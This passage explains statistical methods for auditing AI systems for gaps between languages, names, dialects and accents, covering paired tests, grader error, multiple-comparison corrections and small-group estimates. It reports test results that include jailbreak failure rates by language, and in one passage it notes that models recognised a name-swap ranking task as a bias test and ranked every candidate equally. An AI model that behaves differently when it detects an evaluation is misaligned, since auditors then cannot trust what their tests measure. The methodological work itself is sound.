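- Some Telugu prompts had gone through two translations, from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, so an error in the first could carry over into the second.

In each case, a gap could come from the wording rather than the language. Pairing does not rule this out, because the two versions are no longer the same request.

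A tester can instead have native speakers write original prompts. These prompts have no English counterparts, so the tester has to use the unpaired formula, which in the earlier example means 683 prompts per language instead of 338. Native prompts in two languages may also differ in difficulty. A tester who has the resources for both should use translated prompts to compare languages and native prompts to estimate how often the model fails speakers of each language.

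### The joint multilingual exercise

The network published its report in January 2026, about a year after the tests. Singapore's institute led the work, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Both models are now old, so the report is more useful for its method than as a guide to current systems.

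| Harm category | Prompts in a full language set |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking (attempts to make the model break its rules) | 251 |
| Privacy | 148 |
| Intellectual property | 100 |
| Violent crime | 100 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 |
| Total | 699 |

Not every language had the full set. The Cantonese test used 148 prompts and the Farsi test 248.

A third model graded the answers, and human annotators then checked its grades. Where they disagreed, the published results use the human judgment. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Jailbreaking was the weakest category and intellectual property generally the strongest.

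Vij and colleagues report these rates without confidence intervals. They ran the main test once per language, after trial runs in a few languages gave consistent results. If 11% of prompts have different results in the two languages, as in the earlier example, the smallest detectable gap is about 9 points for a category with 100 prompts and about 3.5 points for the full set of 699. So the largest overall gaps were probably not due to sampling error, but many differences within categories could have been.

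The French results show that a few prompts can produce a difference between languages. Averaged over all the tasks, French and English differed by only about 1 point. On one set of 36 privacy prompts, both models did 6 to 8 points better in French, a difference of two or three prompts.

The Korean results are much stronger, and the report gives enough detail for a paired test. In the jailbreaking category, the English and Korean results differed in 127 cases. A model failed only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29. The difference of 69 is 6.1 times its standard deviation of √127. The counts appear to combine both models' answers to the same prompts, which makes them less informative than 127 independent cases, but even with half the information the ratio would be 4.3. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap, although a systematic problem with the translations could.

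A failure rate "in Telugu" is also harder to interpret than it seems. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Other answers had nothing to do with the question, and annotators often marked them as harmless. A model can therefore get a good safety score because it handles the language poorly. A test that counts only harmful answers may hide a large gap in usefulness, so it should report irrelevant and unreadable answers separately.

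### The later exercise on agents

The network's next exercise tested agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a part of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two models each attempted 156 tasks once in every language. One model handled about 33% to 57% of tasks safely, depending on the language, and the other handled 14% to 35% safely.

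Seah and colleagues say that statistically significant findings are hard to get with 156 tasks, and note that a 2-point difference is only about three tasks. If 40% of tasks succeed, the smallest detectable gap between two languages is about 16 points without pairing, and about 11 with pairing if the results have a correlation of 0.5. One model's best and worst languages differ by 24 points, which is more than either figure, but choosing the two extremes out of nine languages makes a large difference more likely by chance.

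A failure on these tasks didn't always mean unsafe behaviour, because harmless tasks also counted as failures if the agent couldn't use its tools properly. Translators had to translate parts of the tools' code, and mismatches between the task and the code sometimes caused errors. A mistranslated file name could make a language look less safe.

The network has also made little use of prompts from outside the usual English benchmarks. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the exercise on agents, but most of the other tasks came from existing public datasets. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the network's three published joint exercises. They found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, and found no record of Kenya's institute running any. An institute that doesn't run the models can point out that a translated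 prompt makes no sense locally, but it may not be able to test a better one itself.

### When the grader errs more in one language

Many tests use a language model as the grader because reading thousands of answers is slow. The reported failure rate then depends partly on the grader's mistakes. If the grader catches a share s of the failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good answers, a true failure rate of p is reported as ps + (1 − p)f. The next table gives invented figures for one English test and two possible results in a second language.

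| | True failure rate | Failures caught | Good answers wrongly flagged | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Second language, no true gap | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18.0% |
| Second language, true gap of 10 points | 20% | 50% | 1% | 10.8% |

In the second row, a strict grader makes a 7-point gap appear where none exists. In the third, a lenient grader completely hides a 10-point gap. A larger test doesn't fix either problem and only makes the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

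A grader that misses half the failures is realistic. In the joint multilingual exercise, Japanese annotators checked 400 answers from each model. The automated grader had caught 41 of the 81 unacceptable answers they found from one model and 11 of the 30 they found from the other. Relying on the grader alone would have put the first model's failure rate at 10% instead of 20%. The annotators could see the grader's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them agree with it too often, so the grader's real performance could be worse.

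Disagreement between the grader and the annotators also varied by language. It was 18.9% for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu, 8.3% for French and below 5% for some others. The French team reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable, so these figures probably include disputes about whether an answer counted as a refusal.

Graders did worse when judging agents. Seah and colleagues report that one grader disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both graders were usually more lenient than humans but were stricter in Mandarin. Errors in opposite directions are the most likely to distort a comparison, because they add up when one language's rate is subtracted from another's.

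If the tester knows s and f for each language, they can correct the reported rate by subtracting f and dividing the result by s − f. In the last row of the table, (10.8 − 1)/(50 − 1) gives the true 20%. As with wrong group labels, the correction increases the standard error, so the test needs about four times as many prompts for the same precision. The tester also has to estimate s and f from answers that humans have graded. Estimating a 50% catch rate to within 10 points takes about 96 failures, and if one answer in ten is a failure, humans have to read about 960 answers in that language to find them.

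Another check is to give a grader the same answers in several languages. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) uses English, Chinese and mixed-language versions of the same pair of answers. It also swaps the order of the two answers, because graders may favour whichever comes first.

Human graders can create gaps too, especially when each language has a different annotator. In 19 of the Korean jailbreaking cases, only the Korean answer counted as a failure, because the annotators had judged the two answers differently. Across the whole exercise, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers. Vij and colleagues find this encouraging, but it also means that up to a fifth of the mismatches may have come from the graders. Having bilingual annotators grade a shared sample in both languages would show how much of a gap comes from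 the graders.

### Changing only the name or the dialect

Testers can compare user identities without translating anything by changing only the user's name. Economists have long used this method to test employers, most famously in a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which identical CVs got more replies with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They took 12 job applications, 12 loan files and 12 emergency patients, and gave each case 40 pairs of first names and surnames that signalled a race and a sex. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated the cases, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. For the yes-or-no hiring decision, the gap in shortlisting between Black and White applicants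 was −0.2 points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.2).

They also planted known biases in some of the results to check that the analysis could find them. It estimated a planted bias of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48. For a planted bias of 0.10 it estimated 0.08, but the interval included zero. Few audits do this check, although it takes little work and readers learn much more from it than from a statement that nothing was significant.

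One limit of the narrow interval is that it applies to only 12 job applications, and thousands of requests can't show what would happen with others. Another is that when four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models usually described the request as a check for bias, and they always ranked the four equally. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models rarely identified as a test.

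A study of pain treatment got a similar result with a less precise measure. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) described the same patients as men or women of four races, either directly or through a name. Their first study used four models and six cases. The second used 17 models and added 50 cases written by clinicians, and none of its 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Differences in the models' pain ratings were reliably smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. For decisions about strong painkillers, however, the first study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, so Young and Matthews say they detected no difference, rather than that they proved none exists.

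Some audits measure bias by counting the answers that change when the name or sex changes, but this count includes changes with other causes. *Compared to What?* (2026) finds that switching a person's gender changed answers about as often as harmlessly rephrasing the prompt. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out when an audit reports only the difference between failure rates. If 5% of prompts fail only with one name and 5% only with another, 10% of the results change but the failure rates are equal. An audit should report changes in each direction separately, along with the share of answers that change when the tester only rewords the prompt.

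Dialect is harder to isolate than a name because rewriting a sentence in another dialect can alter its meaning or tone. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared how six models labelled the sentiment of posts in African American English and in standard American English. To check for changes introduced by translation, it also translated the standard versions back into African American English and kept only posts that a model labelled the same way in both African American English versions. The label still differed between dialects for 13% to 48% of these posts, depending on the model. Between 82% and 95% of the original disagreement remained, so translation errors explained only a small part of it.

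This is good evidence that dialect affects the models' answers, but a changed label isn't necessarily a failure. Measuring a gap in failure rates requires someone who knows the dialect to judge which label was right. Ideally, speakers of the dialect would also write the posts. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) adds typical dialect features to prompts artificially and acknowledges that this misses much of how people really write.

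### Speech recognition by accent

Most people can't say the same sentence naturally in two accents, so tests of speech recognition across accents have to compare different speakers. Pairing recordings of the same text removes the differences between sentences but not those between voices.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems made roughly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on about 43,000 English utterances from two public collections. The table shows word error rates by accent for two of these models, Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which are similar in size.

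| Accent | Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Australian | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| US | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| England | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| African | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| Indian | 19.0% | 7.8% |

Whisper's 19.0% comes from 511 utterances, and half of the errors were words that nobody had said. Many of those words came from loops in which the system kept repeating a phrase. One loop can add dozens of errors, so a few recordings could account for much of the gap. Ginjala and colleagues also count utterances, not speakers, so their intervals may be too narrow.

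Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that testers should average each speaker's errors before comparing speakers. In their example, where error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group.

Few speech collections have enough speakers to detect small gaps between groups. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) has 8 to 11 hours of speech in each of 12 English accents, but only 10 to 14 speakers per accent. If error rates vary between these speakers as much as in the example from Herron and colleagues, the smallest gap detectable between two groups of ten is about 19 points.

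Herron and colleagues also reanalysed Fair-speech, which has 593 speakers and is one of the two collections in the study by Ginjala and colleagues. The error rate for men at first seemed to be about twice that for women, but the men were also much more likely to be Black. When they compared only speakers who were alike in their other recorded traits, the difference between the sexes was no longer significant, while the higher error rate for Black speakers remained.

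Ginjala and colleagues found the same difference between men and women, and suggest that men's voices have a real effect that shows up because the collection uses controlled sentences. The mix of speakers seems a better explanation, since they found almost no difference between the sexes in their other collection. But splitting 593 people by five traits leaves very few in each group, so the difference may have lost significance partly because the comparison had less statistical power.

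## Testing many groups at once

Splitting speakers by five traits also multiplies the number of comparisons, and each comparison is another chance to find a gap that doesn't exist. Statisticians call this problem multiplicity. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and there are no true gaps, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

In an audit, the tests usually overlap because they share groups. If the earlier budget of 2,000 cases is divided equally among ten groups, and the system fails 10% of the time in every group, there are 45 pairs to compare and no real differences to find. With 45 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding would be 90%. Here it is 63%, because each group appears in nine of the pairs. On average, about two of the 45 differences will be significant by chance.

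### Star signs and aspirin

The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988), in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither*, gave a deliberately absurd example. Its trial compared a month of aspirin with a placebo in 17,187 patients with a suspected heart attack. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin patients and 11.8% of the placebo patients had died of vascular causes, such as heart disease or stroke. Aspirin reduced the odds of such a death by 23%, a result extremely unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.00001).

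The researchers then divided the patients by star sign. With aspirin, the odds of death were 9% higher among those born under Gemini or Libra and 28% lower among everyone else.

An interaction test doesn't reveal the mistake. The two effects differ by 37 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14, which gives a P value of roughly 0.008. But that P value is valid only if someone chose Gemini and Libra before seeing the results. There are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, so a difference this large for one pair isn't surprising.

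EBCTCG's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from a group of breast cancer trialists, includes another case from ISIS-1, an earlier trial of the heart drug atenolol. The drug's benefit was significant only for patients born under Leo when the researchers counted deaths on the first two days, and only for those born under Scorpio when they counted deaths over the first week.

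Two medical subgroups in ISIS-2 produced differences about as large as the one between star signs, and these were more likely to influence prescribing. Aspirin seemed to do nothing for diabetics or for patients who had already had a heart attack, and a doctor could easily have thought of a reason for either result. The ISIS-2 group considered the result for earlier heart attacks implausible, because aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks in the same patients.

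A plausible explanation is weak evidence when someone thinks of it after seeing the data. *Subgroup analysis in clinical trials* (Cook, Gebski and Keech, 2004) mentions published reports that diabetes is more common in boys born in October and lung cancer in people born in March. Both reports included a biological explanation.

In *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims*, Wallach and colleagues (2017) examined 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 of the claims had a significant interaction test. Of those 46, only 13 came from analyses planned in advance, and only one was corrected for multiple testing. Other researchers had tried to confirm just five of the 46, and all five attempts failed.

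Even if 45% of such findings were confirmable, five failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The review is stronger evidence that researchers rarely check subgroup findings than that nearly all of them are false.

### Three corrections on one set of results

Suppose an auditor compares nine groups with a reference group and gets the P values below, sorted from smallest to largest. The other columns show the limits that three common corrections set for each P value.

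| Group | P value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| B | 0.006 | 0.0056 | 0.0063 | 0.0111 |
| C | 0.018 | 0.0056 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 |
| D | 0.020 | 0.0056 | 0.0083 | 0.0222 |
| E | 0.041 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0278 |
| F | 0.12 | 0.0056 | 0.0125 | 0.0333 |
| G | 0.30 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 | 0.0389 |
| H | 0.55 | 0.0056 | 0.0250 | 0.0444 |
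| I | 0.80 | 0.0056 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without any correction, the auditor would report gaps for groups A to E.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each P value must be at most 0.05/9, or 0.0056. Only group A passes. This controls the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false finding across the nine tests. That chance can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, which is 5%, however much the tests overlap.

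Holm's method gives the same guarantee and sometimes detects more gaps. The auditor compares the smallest P value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, then 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first P value that exceeds its limit. The procedure flags groups A and B and stops at C. The limits can grow because every group flagged before the first false positive has a real gap, so each limit only has to protect against errors among the groups that remain.

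Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling the expected share of findings that are false. Each group's limit is its P value's rank divided by nine, times 0.05. The auditor finds the lowest row in the table whose P value is within its limit, and flags that group and every group above it. Here that row is D, so the method flags A to D, including C, even though C's P value is above its own limit. Over many audits, the share of flags that are false will average no more than 5%. If there are no true gaps, any flag is false, and the method has the same 5% chance of raising one as the stricter corrections.

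The Bonferroni correction is still convenient for planning because it depends only on the number of tests. With 200 cases per group, the detectable gap between two groups was 8.4 points. Correcting for nine comparisons raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.77 and the detectable gap to 10.8 points. Correcting for all 45 pairs raises the gap to 12.3 points.

To detect an 8.4-point gap again with nine comparisons, the auditor would need about 333 cases per group. Giving the reference group a larger share of the sample also helps, because every comparison includes it. With 500 cases from the reference group and about 167 from each of the others, the total stays at about 2,000, but the detectable gap falls from 10.8 points to 9.7.

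### Testing in order, and testing everything once

An auditor who knows which groups matter most can avoid dividing the 5% among them. In ordered testing, the auditor ranks the groups in advance and tests each in turn at the full 5% level, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. This keeps the familywise error rate at 5%, because any false findings must start with the first group on the list that has no true gap, and that group has at most a 5% chance of a significant result. Drug developers use this approach for trials with several outcomes, and the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* describes it as the fixed-sequence method.

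Suppose the auditor had chosen to test the nine groups in the order A, E, B, F and then the rest. Ordered testing would flag A, E and B and stop at F. It would find the gap for group E, which all three corrections missed, but would never test C or D. If F had been first, the auditor would have found nothing, not even the gap for group A. Ordered testing therefore works best when earlier evidence, such as complaints from users, points to particular groups.

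Another option is to begin with a single test of whether the groups differ at all, usually the chi-squared test. It divides each group's distance from the overall failure rate by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. With ten groups, a total above 16.9 is significant at the 5% level.

An overall test across all groups can detect a pattern too weak to see in any one pair. Suppose the system fails 8% of the time for five groups and 14% for the other five, with 200 cases in each group. The overall test has about 87% power. A comparison between one 8% group and one 14% group, corrected for all 45 pairs, has only 9% power. An auditor would probably learn that the groups differ, but might not learn which ones the system fails more often.

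Comparisons between pairs of groups need a correction even when the overall test is significant. If one of ten groups has a very high failure rate and the other nine all have the same lower rate, the overall test will almost always be significant. Without a correction, the auditor then has a 57% chance of at least one false finding among the 36 pairs formed by those nine groups.

### The gap between the best and worst groups

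Auditors often summarise many groups by reporting the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. This gap is too large on average, because sampling error usually raises the worst group's measured rate and lowers the best group's. If ten groups each have 200 cases and the same true failure rate of 10%, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The highest and lowest measured rates will then be about 3.1 standard errors apart on average, or 6.5 percentage points.

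The next table divides the same 2,000 cases among different numbers of groups, all with a true failure rate of 10%.

| Number of groups | Cases per group | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 200 | 6.5 points |
| 20 | 100 | 11.2 points |

Even if a system fails equally often for all ten groups, the worst group will typically appear to fail about twice as often as the best. In an ordinary two-group test, any difference above 5.9 percentage points is significant, so the average gap between the worst and best groups would count as significant. A test that accounts for choosing the largest gap among ten groups needs a threshold of about 9.5 points.

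*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that this problem affects every common summary of differences between groups, including ratios and average distances from the mean. The problem can also distort comparisons between traits. If a company divides the same users into 15 age groups and 40 language groups, the system may seem more unequal across languages only because the language groups are smaller.

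They correct for this by subtracting the part due to sampling from the variance of the groups' results. On average, the variance of the observed failure rates equals the variance of the true rates plus the average squared standard error. In the example with ten groups, the average squared standard error is 4.5 (in squared percentage points). If the observed rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, their variance is 9, so the corrected variance is 4.5 and the estimated standard deviation of the true rates is about 2.1 points. If the observed variance is below 4.5, the corrected estimate is zero.

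Analysts often calculate confidence intervals with the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. This resampling adds more sampling error to what is already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract almost twice as much from the result for each bootstrap sample and call this the double-corrected estimate.

In simulations of 100 groups with equal true performance, none of the 95% intervals contained the true variance when the researchers used no correction or only the single correction. With the double correction, more than 99% did. When the groups' true performance differed, the double-corrected intervals contained the true variance in 93% to 95% of simulations, compared with 10% to 15% for the uncorrected intervals.

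Lum and colleagues then tested a model that predicts people's incomes from US census data. The uncorrected intervals suggested that the share of high earners the model found varied across age groups and across racial groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero variation. This doesn't prove that the model works equally well for everyone, because some of the groups were tiny. A variance also doesn't identify which group has the problem, and one badly served group among a hundred will hardly change it, so an auditor should still publish each group's rate.

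### Searching through combinations of traits

Testing one trait at a time can miss a problem completely. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a system that approves every Black man and every White woman but rejects every Black woman and every White man. If the four groups are equally common, the system approves half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all White people.

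Real systems can show milder versions of this. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in later experiments by the same researchers, common methods for making systems fairer often equalised results for each trait but left substantial gaps between intersectional groups, which combine several traits.

The number of possible groups grows very fast as traits are added. With ten yes-or-no traits, a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each one, which gives 3¹⁰ − 1, or 59,048, possible groups. A Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons raises the significance threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.9, so detecting a given gap takes only about four times as many cases in each group. The bigger problem is that most of the groups are tiny. Specifying all ten traits divides people into 1,024 groups, so a test on 2,000 people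 would have an average of about two in each.

When groups are defined by combinations of many traits, there are too many to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a well-known machine learning problem that probably has no fast solution that works in every case. In practice, an auditor can often find a badly served group by training an ordinary model to predict the system's errors from people's traits.

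The search has to be limited to certain groups, because a group defined as exactly the people an imperfect system got wrong will always have a 100% failure rate. Kearns and colleagues allow only groups that a simple rule can define. They also weight each gap by the group's share of the population, so a 20-point gap for 1% of people counts as 0.2 points. The weighting prevents noise in tiny groups from dominating the search, but makes severe harm to a small minority look trivial.

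*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method for drawing valid conclusions about many overlapping groups. An auditor can flag a group, reporting that its gap is too large, or certify it, reporting that the system works well enough for it. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they control the familywise error rate for certificates and only the false discovery rate for flags.

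For certificates, the auditor uses the bootstrap to create many alternative versions of the audit data and records the largest error across all groups in each version, after scaling for group size. The distribution of these largest errors is then used to set a confidence bound for every group at once. Overlapping groups tend to have similar errors, and the bootstrap accounts for this, so the method can detect more than a Bonferroni correction can.

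Cherian and Candès applied their flagging method to data on 6,781 people from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They measured how often the tool gave a high-risk label to people who didn't reoffend within two years. Journalists had already shown that this happened more often to Black defendants than to White ones. Cherian and Candès searched combinations of race, sex and age, and found that the problem among Black defendants mainly affected younger people. They also flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

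The method's guarantees hold only for large samples. In the hardest simulation, false certificates were supposed to occur in at most 10% of runs. They occurred in 17% of runs with 400 cases and 9.5% of runs with 1,600.

### Confirming a discovered group on new data

If an auditor picks the group with the highest failure rate and then tests it on the same data, any chance failures that led to its selection also count as evidence in the test. If ten groups of 200 again all have a true failure rate of 10%, the worst will have an observed rate of about 13.3% on average. An auditor who compares that group with the other nine on the same data will wrongly find a significantly higher failure rate about 22% of the time. On new data, the group's expected rate returns to 10% and the chance of that error falls to 2.5%.

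Cherian and Candès therefore recommend splitting the data when nobody can list the groups in advance, using one part to find groups and the other to test them. Whether splitting is better than correcting for multiple tests depends on how many groups are searched. The next table is for a comparison between a group of 200 cases and the other 1,800.

| Approach | Detectable gap |
|---|---|
| All the data, corrected for 10 groups | 8.2 points |
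| All the data, corrected for 59,048 groups | 12.9 points |
| Search one half, test a single group on the other half | 8.9 points |

For a short list of groups, testing every group on all the data and correcting for the number of tests works better than splitting the data. Splitting, which uses one part of the data to find a badly served group and the other to test it, becomes better at around 30 groups, provided the search picks the right group. An auditor who can collect more data can search all the existing data and test on the new data. The clinic, for example, could search all of January's calls for a badly served group and test that group on February's.

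Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used separate data to find groups and to test them in a study of a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Software sorted about 22,000 images into 15 groups by their appearance and the model's predictions. The researchers then assigned another 22,000 images to the same groups and tested each group against all the others, with a Bonferroni correction. Accuracy differed significantly for 11 of these 15 groups, compared with 8 of 17 groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex, race and type of X-ray.

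Some of the discovered groups were useful. One contained many patients with pacemakers, and in another, associated with heavier men, the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts. Others are harder to interpret. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly every patient. Because the software used the model's predictions to form the groups, it could put many of the false alarms in one group, so a high error rate there is less surprising than in a group defined by age. Several groups had no clear description. The tests also counted images instead of patients, and many patients in this collection have several images, so the P values are probably too small.

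Separate data protects against chance findings from searching many groups, but not against problems that both halves of the data share. If the same hospital labelled all the images and mislabelled those of one kind of patient, the error would appear in the second half too. Cook and colleagues consider replication in an independent study the strongest support for a subgroup finding.

### Whether to correct

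A correction protects people who build or use a system from false accusations. False findings can also harm the people an audit is meant to protect. Lum and colleagues warn that retraining a model to remove a gap that doesn't exist will probably make it less useful for every group.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps easier to miss. Suppose an audit compares nine groups with a reference group, and three have a true gap of 8.4 points while the other six have none. With 200 cases per group and no correction, the auditor will on average find 2.4 of the three gaps and report 0.3 false positives. With a Bonferroni correction, the auditor will find about 1.5 gaps and report 0.03 false positives. The correction therefore prevents about one false positive in every four such audits, but causes the auditor to miss almost one more real gap in each audit.

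Small groups lose the most from correcting for multiple comparisons, because their gaps were already the hardest to detect. The correction also depends on how many other groups the auditor tests. Adding Korean to the audit makes a gap for Telugu speakers harder to declare significant, even though the gap does them the same harm. A developer could exploit this by adding groups that nobody expects to have a problem.

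The star-sign example is also a poor guide to how often audits find false gaps. Nobody has a good reason to think star signs affect how well aspirin works, so any difference is almost certainly luck. Accents plausibly affect speech recognition, so a significant result for an accent is much more likely to be real. This argument is weaker when an audit searches thousands of combinations, most of which nobody had reason to suspect.

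Statisticians and economists haven't agreed on when to correct for multiple tests. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, told the FDA that the practice had become "quite confused (and confusing!)". Some auditors make no correction, including those who ran an official British test of police face recognition.

The best way to limit false positives depends on what happens after a finding. If a flag only leads an engineer to listen to more recordings, a false one does little harm, and controlling the false discovery rate at 10% is reasonable. If a flag could lead to a fine or a public accusation, the auditor should control the familywise error rate or confirm the result on new data first.

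A developer that wants to show that no group has an important gap must pass an equivalence test for every group. It can run each test at the usual 5% level, because a group with a gap beyond the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. But if nine tests were independent and each had 80% power, a system with no gaps would pass all nine only 13% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1.8 times as many cases per group.

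*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes measures that, like equivalence tests, reward a developer for collecting more data, but it acknowledges that extremely small groups remain hard to assess.

Whichever correction auditors choose, they should publish the uncorrected P values and say how many groups they tested, including those with unremarkable results. Readers who have more to lose from a false alarm, or from a missed gap, can then apply a different correction.

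## Estimating failure rates in small groups

An auditor may have only 20 cases from a group and no way to get more. For example, a clinic might receive 20 calls a year from speakers of a particular dialect. If the booking system fails on one call, the observed failure rate is 5%, and the auditor has to estimate how far the true rate could be from that. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help with this, and the auditor has no new data to confirm the result.

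### Intervals for very small counts

The usual 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 1 failure in 20, the standard error is 4.9 points, so the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. A negative failure rate is impossible, but the more serious problem is that the upper end is too low. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so a group that has few failures by luck also gets a small standard error.

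The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 5%, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate. For example, if the true rate were 20%, the standard error would be 8.9 points. The observed rate would be only 1.7 standard errors too low, so the interval includes 20%.

The exact interval uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. It excludes a failure rate only if that rate gives less than a 2.5% chance of as few failures as the test found, or less than a 2.5% chance of as many.

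| Method | 95% interval for 1 failure in 20 | How often it contains a true rate of 5%, with 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −4.6% to 14.6% | 64% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 92% |
| Exact | 0.1% to 24.9% | 98% |

The Wald interval does so badly mainly because 36% of such groups have no failures, which gives the interval zero width. The Wilson interval is a good default. The exact interval is wider, but it is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, so it suits a developer who wants to claim that a group's failure rate is below some limit.

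When a group has no observed failures, the bootstrap can't show how uncertain its failure rate is, because resampling 20 successes always produces 20 successes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 cases, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15.

Other measures can have a milder version of the same problem. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, September 2026) used simulations to test Wald intervals for an index that combines a patient group's death rate with how much two models differ in accuracy on that group. The 95% intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 patients, 92.9% with 25 and 94.5% with 50. Significance tests were much less reliable. With 25 patients and no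 true difference between the models, the procedure falsely detected a difference in 60.6% of runs, about twice as often as the large-sample formula predicted.

### Shrinkage

A better interval describes the uncertainty correctly but doesn't reduce it. To reduce it, the auditor needs more information, some of which can come from the other groups. Shrinkage uses this information by pulling a small group's estimate towards the average of the other groups.

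Suppose a group has 8 failures in 40 cases, a rate of 20%. The average across groups is 10%, and the true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 3 points, which the auditor can estimate with the variance correction of Lum and colleagues. At the average rate of 10%, 40 cases give a standard error of 4.7 points. The group's own result then gets this weight:

3² / (3² + 4.7²) = 9 / (9 + 22.5) = 0.29

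The observed rate is 10 points above the average, so the new estimate is 10% + 0.29 × 10 = 12.9%. With 400 cases and the same observed rate, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 18%.

This formula comes from Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. They also found that 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time when standard errors used a variance pooled across all groups, but too rarely when they used each small group's own variance.

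If the assumptions hold, the typical error in the example falls from 4.7 points to 2.5. Getting the same precision from the group's own data would take 140 cases instead of 40.

That improvement is an average over many groups, and shrinkage makes the estimates for some unusual groups worse. The 95% interval for the shrunken estimate runs from 7.9% to 17.8%, so it misses the group's true failure rate if that rate is 20%. Under the model, such a group is almost impossible, because 20% is more than three standard deviations above the average.

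Suppose the auditor investigates any group of 40 whose estimated failure rate is above 15%. With raw rates, they would investigate a group with a true rate of 20% about 71% of the time, and a group with an average rate of 10% about 10% of the time. With shrunken estimates, they would almost never investigate the average group, but they would investigate the group with the 20% rate only 9% of the time. An audit meant to find badly served groups should therefore publish the raw rate and its interval next to the shrunken estimate.

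### A test that changes with group size

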